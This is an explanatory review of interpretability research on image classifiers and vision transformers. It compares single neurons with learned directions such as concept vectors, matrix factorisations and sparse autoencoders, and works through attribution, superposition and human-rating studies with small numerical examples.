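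Cao and colleagues also used the groups to examine photographs that ResNet-50 wrongly classified as bees. Many of these strongly activated a group for pink petals and another for green backgrounds. When they removed both groups, the network stopped predicting "bee", whereas removing random neurons barely changed its probabilities. They also checked the labels against each group's effect, not only its activation, by finding the images whose "bee" score fell most when the group was removed. These images showed petals or green backgrounds.

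### Paths of single neurons through a ViT

Wang and colleagues look for the opposite of a group: a path with just one MLP hidden unit in each block. Instead of scoring each unit separately, they score the units on a path together. If v₁ to v_N are the units' activations and g₁ to g_N the rates at which the probability of the correct class changes with them, the joint attribution score is

JAS = (v₁ + … + v_N) · average of (g₁ + … + g_N),

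where the average is taken while all the units rise together from zero to their actual values, in 20 steps. The search starts in the first block and picks the unit with the highest score. In each later block, it adds the unit that gives the highest joint score with those already chosen. It never revises an earlier choice, so it can miss a better path.

The joint score ranks paths but doesn't measure how much they contribute to the probability. Suppose two units have activations of 3 and 1 and constant rates of 0.1 and 0.5. Multiplying each activation by its own rate gives 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. The joint score is (3 + 1) × (0.1 + 0.5) = 2.4, because it also multiplies each activation by the other unit's rate. In ViT-L/32, the average joint score was 1.0086, although a probability cannot change by more than 1.

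Wang and colleagues then compared these paths with paths made of the most active unit in each block. The earlier figures for ViT-B/16 were typical of the supervised models, but the effect was much larger in MAE. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after zeroing or doubling the selected units.

| Model | Most active units zeroed | Path units zeroed | Most active units doubled | Path units doubled |
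|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | −0.15 | −3.81 | −0.45 | +3.06 |
| ViT-L/32 | +0.16 | −5.28 | −0.86 | +5.02 |
| MAE-B/16 | −2.80 | −26.50 | −1.00 | +7.28 |

Doubling the most active units made every model slightly worse, so high activation was a poor guide to which units help the prediction. But the comparison favours the paths, because only the search for paths uses the correct class of each image. Doubling path units is therefore not a way to build a better classifier, since it requires knowing the correct class in advance.

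The advantage almost disappeared in a different test. For each class, Wang and colleagues kept five hidden units in each of twelve blocks and zeroed the rest. Accuracy was 54.1% with units chosen by the joint score and 53.2% with the most active units. Both figures may be too high, because the units kept for each test image were those selected for its class, which provides information about the correct answer.

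### High activation and high contribution

A unit can be active without being helpful. The simplest case is in the last stage of ResNet-50, because each class score is a weighted sum of the channels' means. Suppose an image of a remote control activates three channels as follows.

| Channel | Mean activation | Weight for "remote control" | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark background | 9 | 0 | 0 |
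| Keyboard keys | 6 | −0.5 | −3 |
| Round buttons | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |

Ranking the channels by activation puts the dark background first and the round buttons last, while ranking them by contribution puts the round buttons first. Zeroing the background channel doesn't change the score, and zeroing the keyboard channel raises it by 3. In this layer, a channel's contribution is exactly the amount the score would drop without it. In earlier layers, the contribution and the drop can differ. For the pair of channels that back each other up, removing either one alone doesn't change the score, but integrated gradients give each a contribution of 0.5.

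Achtibat and colleagues found a real case like this in a VGG-16, where four filters responded to buttons and keys with partly similar activation maps. For the class "remote control", two filters for round buttons had positive relevance and a filter for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For "laptop computer", the signs were almost reversed. The fourth filter had little relevance for either class but a lot for "typewriter keyboard". Someone who labelled all four filters "buttons" from their activations might take them for duplicates, but the network uses the differences between them to separate the classes.

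Achtibat and colleagues therefore also choose a channel's example images by relevance instead of activation. These images show what the channel is used for, but one channel can have a different set for each class.

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) compares activations and contributions across ResNet-50 on 50,000 ImageNet images. It uses integrated gradients to estimate how much each entry of a layer adds to the predicted class's score, then sums these estimates within each channel. The sum serves as a summary function, but it counts each position only to the extent that it affects the output.

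At every depth, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were, and they became more concentrated in later layers. Highly active channels could also have negative contributions. In early layers, a channel that contributed strongly for a prediction at some positions tended to contribute strongly against it at others. This tendency weakened with depth, so channels in later layers more often contributed either for or against a prediction, rather than both. Adding up a channel's contributions across positions can hide the early-layer pattern, because +5 at one position and −5 at another sum to zero.

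Melander and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders to find groups of channels that contribute together, and others that activate together. For each class, they took the group most closely associated with it and removed that group's main channels. Using the contribution-based groups disabled the chosen class more effectively and with fewer channels removed. For "black widow", removing 2% of a layer's channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected.

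Melander and colleagues applied the same method to a ViT-B by treating tokens as positions and hidden dimensions as channels. Contributions were again sparser than activations and a better guide to which units to remove, but the effects were weaker than in ResNet-50, partly because the residual stream carries information past any single MLP. Removing a whole MLP lowered performance by only about 10%, which limits the effect of removing a few of its hidden units. They add that summing over tokens may not suit a ViT, which has no built-in equivariance.

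In the last MLP of a model that classifies from the class token, summing contributions includes only the class token's contribution, while summing activations mostly counts the patches.

The gap between the two was widest for residual stream dimensions. In the deeper half of the ViT, removing the dimensions most prominent in a class's activation group hurt other classes more than the class itself. Melander and colleagues suggest that some of these dimensions represent a class but make the model less likely to predict it. A label such as "dog" could therefore fit a dimension's activations well even though removing the dimension makes the model more likely to predict "dog".

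## Single neurons compared with learned directions

Channels and hidden dimensions are both coordinates of a layer's vectors, so labeling or ablating them one at a time assumes that single coordinates, or axes, are meaningful. That assumption can be wrong. In a ViT's residual stream, Melander and colleagues found dimensions that were prominent for one class but whose removal hurt other classes more. One possible explanation is that the network stores the class along a direction that combines many dimensions, none of which is a meaningful unit by itself. Whether an axis is special depends partly on the operations the network applies to the vector next.

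### Why a nonlinearity singles out the axes

Suppose two units have the values (2, −1) before ReLU, which turns them into (2, 0). The same point can also be described in axes turned by 45 degrees, using the rule

(a, b) → ( (a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2 ).

ReLU changes the point (2, −1) to (2, 0). Turning the axes 45 degrees clockwise first makes the point's coordinates about (2.12, 0.71). Both are positive, so ReLU doesn't change them, and turning the axes back gives (2, −1). A network with rotated axes would compute something different, because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately.

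Reordering the units and multiplying a unit by a positive number are the only changes to the axes before ReLU that later weights can undo. If channels 17 and 18 were swapped, for example, a snow detector would still be one channel. With GELU, later weights can undo only reordering.

The residual stream of a ViT has no such nonlinearity. Apart from normalisation, each block reads from the stream and writes to it through linear maps. If a later unit reads the values (2, −1) with the weights (1, 3), it gets 2 − 3 = −1. Rotating both by 45 degrees gives the values (2.12, 0.71) and the weights (−1.41, 2.83), and the result is still −1.

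One could therefore rotate everything the network writes to the stream, including the patch embeddings, position embeddings and class token, and rotate all the weights that read from it in the same way. Every class score would stay the same, but each of the 768 dimensions would become a mixture of the old ones, so a label for the old dimension 300 would no longer describe the new one.

### Normalisation and the optimiser

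Layer normalisation complicates this argument because it subtracts the average of a token's coordinates, which depends on the axes. The token (3, 1) has an average of 2 and becomes (1, −1). After the 45-degree turn, the token is (1.41, 2.83), with an average of 2.12. Subtracting that average gives (−0.71, 0.71), and undoing the turn gives (0, 1) instead of (1, −1).

However, subtracting the mean singles out only one direction, the one in which all coordinates are equal. A rotation that keeps this direction fixed gives the same result before or after the subtraction, so 767 of the 768 dimensions remain free to rotate among themselves. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't restrict these rotations further. Layer normalisation also has a learned scale for each coordinate, but this can be multiplied into the weights of the next linear map. Normalisation therefore limits the possible rotations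 but doesn't make single dimensions natural units.

Training may still favour the axes. Plain gradient descent takes the same step whichever axes describe the weights. Adam, a common optimiser for Transformers, divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so its step depends on the axes. At the start of training, a gradient of (3, 1) leads to a step proportional to (1, 1). In axes turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (1.41, 2.83) and the step is again proportional to (1, 1), but in the original axes that step is (1.41, 0), which points in a different direction. Adam could therefore align concepts with residual dimensions even though the finished network would work without this alignment. How strongly it does so in a particular ViT has to be measured.

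The architecture gives the reading points discussed so far unequal claims to meaningful axes.

| Reading point | Next operation | Could one rotate the axes without changing the output? |
|---|---|---|
| CNN channel before ReLU | ReLU on each channel | No |
| ResNet-50 block, after the addition | ReLU on each channel | No |
| ViT MLP hidden unit before GELU | GELU on each unit | No |
| ViT MLP output | Addition to the residual stream | Yes, together with the stream |
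| ViT residual stream or encoder output | Normalisation, then linear maps | Yes, apart from one direction |
| ViT queries and keys | Dot product | Yes, if both rotate together |

The MLP hidden units that Kwon and colleagues trace are therefore better candidates for units than the 768 encoder outputs that CLIP-Dissect and *LINE* label, or the MLP outputs that Dorszewski and colleagues label. An encoder output dimension may still match a concept well, but the architecture gives no reason to expect it.

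### Network Dissection's rotation test

In 2017, Bau and colleagues directly tested whether individual channels are easier to interpret than random mixtures of channels. If interpretable concepts lie along most directions in a layer, the two should be equally easy to label. The alternative hypothesis was that training aligns concepts with individual channels, in which case mixing the channels should destroy many of the matches between channels and concepts. They treated the first hypothesis as the default because an earlier study had found no difference between high-level units and random combinations of them.

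Network Dissection applied a random rotation Q to the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. Each new unit was a weighted sum of all 256 channels, with weights typically around 1/16 in size. The rotated units detected 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original channels. When the axes were turned only part of the way towards Q, the count fell further as the rotation grew.

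The rotation removes no information, because a network can recover the original layer f(x) from the rotated layer r = Q f(x) by computing Qᵀr, and then make the same predictions. Two layers can therefore support equally accurate classification even if one has far more interpretable channels.

The 80% fall is in the number of distinct concepts detected, and the number of interpretable units may have fallen by a different amount. If ten channels detected snow and nine of them stopped, the count of concepts would stay the same. The test is good evidence that AlexNet's channels match concepts better than random mixtures of channels do, but random mixtures are a weak baseline, and the test included no directions chosen to match concepts. Bau and colleagues expected some concepts to align with combinations of several units. Because they tested a CNN, the result doesn't settle whether the dimensions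 of a ViT's residual stream match concepts better than arbitrary directions do.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A widely discussed explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network encodes more patterns than it has neurons. For example, two channels after ReLU might have to represent three concepts.

| Concept | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 1 | 0 |
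| Dog | 0 | 1 |
| Wheel | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Each concept has its own direction, but channel 1 responds to both snow and wheels, and channel 2 to both dogs and wheels. The channel values are therefore ambiguous: a wheel produces the same two values as snow and a dog together when each has a strength of 0.71. The arrangement works well only if snow and dogs rarely appear in the same place, so superposition suits concepts that are absent most of the time.

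A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. In a layer with no nonlinearity, two concepts could lie along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both units would then respond to both concepts, even though there are as many units as concepts. A rotation would give each concept its own unit here, but not in the table's example, where three concepts share two axes. Finding that a neuron responds to unrelated things therefore doesn't show whether superposition is the cause.

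### Several channels for one concept

One way to handle polysemantic neurons is to keep the channel as the unit but allow it more than one label. Wang, Lee and Qi, in *HINT*, score every channel against every concept in a hierarchy that runs from "canine" up to "mammal" and "animal". For each concept, they use gradients to find the most important positions in a layer, then train a linear classifier to separate the vectors at those positions from those for other concepts and background. They therefore compute the channel scores from patch representations.

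A channel's score is based on its Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much the channel adds to different sets of other channels. If two channels are useless alone but together raise the classifier's output by 0.4, each has a Shapley value of 0.2. Testing the channels one at a time would give both a score of zero.

In a late convolutional layer of VGG-19, channel 445 contributed most to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", and also contributed to "canine". One broad label could cover all of these. Channel 199 is harder to label because it contributed to both "bird" and "car". When Wang, Lee and Qi applied the bird classifier to pictures, it responded to the bodies of birds and the wheels of cars. Their contribution scores use absolute values, so a high score could mean that a channel counts against a concept, but the response to wheels makes it more likely that birds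 and cars share something in this layer.

They also measured how many channels a classifier needs to locate an object. They trained classifiers for "animal" on the highest-scoring channels of one layer and tested them on photographs of birds. The table shows the share of photographs in which the predicted and true boxes had an IoU above 50%.

| Channels used | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
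| 10% | 66.6% | 60.2% | 49.0% |
| 20% | 65.2% | 67.1% | 55.8% |
| 40% | 61.3% | 77.3% | 52.8% |
| 80% | 64.8% | 80.2% | 56.2% |

In VGG-16, a classifier using about 50 of the 512 channels did as well as one using 400. In ResNet-50, accuracy rose by 20 points as the classifier gained channels. Wang, Lee and Qi conclude that few channels in VGG-16 but most in ResNet-50 contribute to recognising animals. But the measure is higher when the classifier finds the bird's whole outline, so the extra channels in ResNet-50 may encode the bird's edges rather than the concept "animal".

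### Concept vectors and factorisations

Researchers can also study directions in a layer's activation space instead of single neurons. To find a direction for a concept, a researcher records the layer's activations for examples of the concept and for random images, then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier's weights give the direction, which is called a concept activation vector. For example, if the classifier computes 2a₁ + a₂ − 4 from two activations and labels an image "snow" when the result is positive, the vector is (2, 1). A concept activation vector can represent a concept spread over many channels, but it depends on the chosen examples and random images.

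Factorisation methods find directions without labelled examples. They take a matrix A with one row per activation vector and one column per channel, and approximate it as

A ≈ Z Dᵀ.

Each column of D is a direction, and each row of Z gives the strengths of the directions in one activation vector. The methods differ in the conditions they impose:

- Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions that account for as much of the variance as possible.
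- Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose strengths vary independently, and they need not be perpendicular.
- Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in Z or D.

These conditions can determine which concepts the method finds. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) compared the methods on a layer they had built from edge filters with known differences in frequency, angle and phase. Phase determines which side of an edge is dark. ICA recovered all three properties, PCA missed the angle, and NMF found none.

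They then used a million ImageNet images to study the first two layers of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). For each image they took the vector at one random position, staying away from the border to avoid padding effects. With 16 components, ICA found all seven expected properties in both layers. PCA missed two in the first layer and one in the second. But they had taken the list of properties from an earlier study of individual neurons, so the test mainly shows that ICA can recover what researchers had already found by looking at neurons. They also judged the results by eye, and warn that people tend to notice the changes they expect.

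### Sparse autoencoders

PCA cannot find more directions than a layer has channels, which is a problem if the network uses superposition. A sparse autoencoder can learn many more, because it allows only a few of them to be active at once. Researchers call the learned directions features. In the TopK version, the two steps are

z = TopK( W_enc (x − b) ),

x̂ = W_dec z + b.

Here x is a token, b is a learned offset, and z is the list of feature activations. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights so that the reconstruction x̂ is close to x.

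The three directions for snow, dogs and wheels can serve as a small autoencoder with k = 1 and no offset. For the token (2.1, 1.9), their activations are 2.1, 1.9 and 2.83. TopK keeps only the wheel activation, and the reconstruction is (2, 2). The original values fit "snow and a dog" slightly better than "a wheel". The autoencoder represents the token as a wheel because k = 1 limits it to one concept, so part of the explanation reflects the choice of k rather than the network.

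In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues trained such autoencoders on every layer of the residual stream in three ViTs: a supervised model, CLIP and DINOv2. (This is a different group from the Kim and colleagues who study pointwise feature vectors.) They used the class token and any registers as well as the patch tokens. People annotated 200 features per layer, about 6,600 in all. The features progressed from colours and lines to objects, much as Dorszewski and colleagues found for neurons.

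In early layers, some of these features respond to particular rows, columns or patches regardless of what the image shows. One first-layer feature detects L-shaped corners that fit neatly within the patch grid, but not corners split between patches. Replacing neurons with learned directions therefore doesn't remove the effects of position embeddings and patch boundaries. It also doesn't guarantee one concept per unit; the annotators' categories include "polysemantic" and "uninterpretable".

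### A circuit made of vectors

Directions can also take the place of neurons in circuits. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, build a graph for one class in which every node is the centre of a cluster of activation vectors. The method has three steps:

1. Divide photographs of the class into segments by clustering the network's own activations, starting at the highest layer and subdividing each segment in the layer below.
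2. Pass each segment through the network with the rest of the picture set to zero, average the activations over positions, and cluster these averages. Each cluster centre is a concept.
3. Connect concepts in different layers with the help of concept activation vectors.

A link from "wheel" to "wheel on the road" in a later layer is tested with a concept activation vector trained for "wheel". The link's weight is the fraction of segments showing a wheel on the road for which a small step along that vector would bring the later activations closer to the centre of "wheel on the road". If it would in 45 of 50 segments, the weight is 0.9. The weight ignores the size of the influence, so a tiny positive effect in all 50 segments gives a weight of 1.

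In a VGG-16 graph for "tow truck", the concept "wheel on the road" receives links from wheels and areas of asphalt. These two links would be less clear in a graph of channels if several channels shared the wheel concept. When ResNet-50 classified a tricycle as a rickshaw, the graph traced the error to the vehicle's folding hood and the background.

To check the concepts, Kowal and colleagues chose 50 ImageNet classes and suppressed one randomly chosen concept at each of four layers. Accuracy fell faster than when they suppressed random directions. Random directions are a weak baseline, and Bau and colleagues used the same one in the rotation test, where channels did better. Neither experiment compares channels with concept vectors.

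### What people recognise in ResNet-50 and VGG-16

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, made that comparison in three online experiments, in which 481 people gave 16,835 responses. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that didn't, and chose which of two further images belonged with the strongly activating ones. The choice should be easy if the unit responds to one recognisable pattern. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

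The researchers tested 80 channels from 43 layers of ResNet-50 and 80 from 11 layers of VGG-16. They measured the channels after ReLU, where the case for treating single axes as meaningful units is strongest. To find a matching direction for each channel, they took the 300 images that activated it most, used NMF to learn ten directions from the whole layer's activations on those images, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest.

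In the usual version of this task, participants can answer correctly without noticing what a channel detects. If the images that activate the channel most all show fish and those that activate it least all show monkeys, a participant can choose the picture that isn't a monkey. In the second and third experiments, Colin and colleagues therefore chose low-activation images from the same ImageNet classes as the high-activation ones, or from related classes.

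| Network | Matched classes | Neurons | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG-16 | Yes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People did better with learned directions in all three experiments, and in ResNet-50 the lead grew from 4.7 to 8.9 points once the classes matched. Class-based shortcuts therefore don't explain the advantage, although Colin and colleagues inspected trials and found that their control only partly worked. Performance with directions also improved in deeper layers, while performance with neurons showed no significant trend. A separate check found that the class scores were at least as sensitive to the directions as to the neurons, so the directions also matter to the network's output.

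Despite the matching, the comparison is not entirely even. If a channel responds to dogs and wheels, the selected direction might cover only the dogs. Its images will be easier to recognise, but it won't explain the channel's response to wheels, and participants never saw the other nine directions. Colin and colleagues also did not test the directions that NMF would learn from a layer's activations on all images. Even with single neurons, participants chose correctly in more than three quarters of trials.

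The choice of unit also changed the ranking of the two networks. With learned directions, ResNet-50 was more interpretable than VGG-16, by 85.1% to 81.5%. With neurons, the two did not differ significantly. Colin and colleagues attribute this to stronger superposition in ResNet-50. As evidence, they measure how close each learned direction d comes to a single axis among p channels:

( √p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂ ) / ( √p − 1 ),

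where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖d‖₂ is the length of d. With four channels, (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 1, (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 0.59 and (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0. The average was 0.40 in ResNet-50 and 0.45 in VGG-16.

This difference fits the result from *HINT* that ResNet-50 spreads "animal" over more channels. The difference is weaker evidence of superposition, because a network can spread each concept over many channels without having more concepts than channels.

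### Raw neurons and features in vision Transformers

Kim, Kim and colleagues compared raw neurons in ViTs with sparse autoencoder features. They randomly sampled 640 units per layer from both groups and showed raters each unit's most activating images and patches, with class information, without telling them whether it was a neuron or a feature. Raters judged whether each unit was interpretable by answering "yes" (1), "maybe" (0.5) or "no" (0). The raters were the researchers themselves and 16 recruits without experience in the field. Both the researchers and the recruits rated features well above neurons in every layer.

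The neurons in this test seem to come from the residual stream, like the features. If so, the test compares learned directions with axes that the architecture does little to single out, and the result is close to what we would expect from the rotation argument. The test doesn't show that features would do better than MLP hidden units, whose axes GELU fixes. Colin and colleagues made a fairer comparison by reading neurons after ReLU, and found a smaller but still clear advantage for directions.

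Kim, Kim and colleagues also built circuits from both kinds of unit. They measured a circuit's faithfulness, or how much of a prediction it preserves, by keeping its units and setting all others to their median values. If the class score is 10 in the full network, 2 with every unit at its median and 8 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is (8 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 75%. The table gives averages over circuits of different sizes, on 1,500 ImageNet images.

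| Model | Random neurons | Selected neurons | Random features | Selected features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | 24.9% | 61.4% | 30.2% | 94.1% |
| DINOv2 | 24.7% | 42.8% | 27.5% | 85.1% |
| CLIP | 25.0% | 32.4% | 27.0% | 82.3% |

Part of the gap arises because the autoencoder has to represent each token with a few active features. A short list of features can therefore cover most of a token, while the same number of neurons covers a small share of its 768 values. The result is strong evidence that features give shorter explanations, but weaker evidence that each feature has a clearer meaning. The figures also depend on how the researchers choose the units. Before they corrected for noisy gradients, the selected neurons in the supervised ViT scored 26.3%, barely more than random ones, and the selected features scored 74.2%.

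Features also helped researchers reduce a model's reliance on misleading cues. The supervised ViT, for example, partly recognised freight cars by the graffiti on them. In seven classes with such cues, the researchers traced a circuit from a single image and removed one feature. A measure of how well the model distinguishes the real class from the cue alone rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. The watermark filter that Achtibat and colleagues studied in VGG-16 also responded to whiskers and webs, so removing it would risk more side effects. A direct test would remove the same cue by both methods in the same network, but nobody has done this yet.

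### The case for keeping neurons

Neurons are practical to use because they come with the network. Two researchers who load the same ResNet-50 find the same channel 17, and all the channels together reproduce the layer exactly. To get learned directions, researchers must choose a method, a data set and the number of directions, then run a second round of training or fitting. Kim, Kim and colleagues report training times of 12 to 14 hours on one graphics card for their autoencoders. Computing a connectome for one class takes about 15 minutes for four layers and 36 hours for all layers.

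Learned directions also leave part of each token undescribed. Kim, Kim and colleagues accepted an autoencoder if the squared length of its error was below 15% of the token's squared length, which allows an error almost 39% as long as the token. Their circuits include the error as a node, and in one circuit an error node contributes to a feature that responds to the left side of objects. The network therefore uses a part of the token that the learned concepts do not describe. An explanation based on neurons has no such remainder, although its labels can be wrong.

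The results also depend on the method. Colin and colleagues found their recognisable directions with NMF, although NMF had recovered none of the known properties in the filter bank that Dey and colleagues built. Colin and colleagues preferred NMF to sparse autoencoders because they consider it more stable, and because an autoencoder can learn directions with negative weights, which activations after ReLU can never point along. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, which Kim, Kim and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. If two runs produce different sets of concepts, a researcher needs a further reason to say that the network uses one set and not the other.

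Some of the evidence against neurons may also reflect how researchers describe them. Colin and colleagues showed participants only a unit's strongest and weakest responses. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) argues that high thresholds give a partial view, and can make a layer look uninterpretable when its lower activations follow clear concepts, or interpretable when they do not. Its method divides a neuron's activations into ranges and describes each range with a logical formula, such as "snow or dog". In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) use only forward passes through the network to compute a vector for each neuron that allows it to take part in several concepts. They report that changing a neuron according to its vector has the expected effect on the output. Both methods treat neurons as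 polysemantic and try to describe each neuron's mixture of concepts instead of replacing the neuron.

The argument that the network itself fixes its neurons is strongest for channels followed by ReLU and for MLP hidden units. In a ViT's residual stream, the dimensions are fixed only by how the stored weights are written. A different set of weights could give identical predictions for every image with almost entirely different dimensions. Using residual dimensions still requires no second training run and leaves no reconstruction error, but experiments are needed to show whether a dimension is part of the network or only part of its description.
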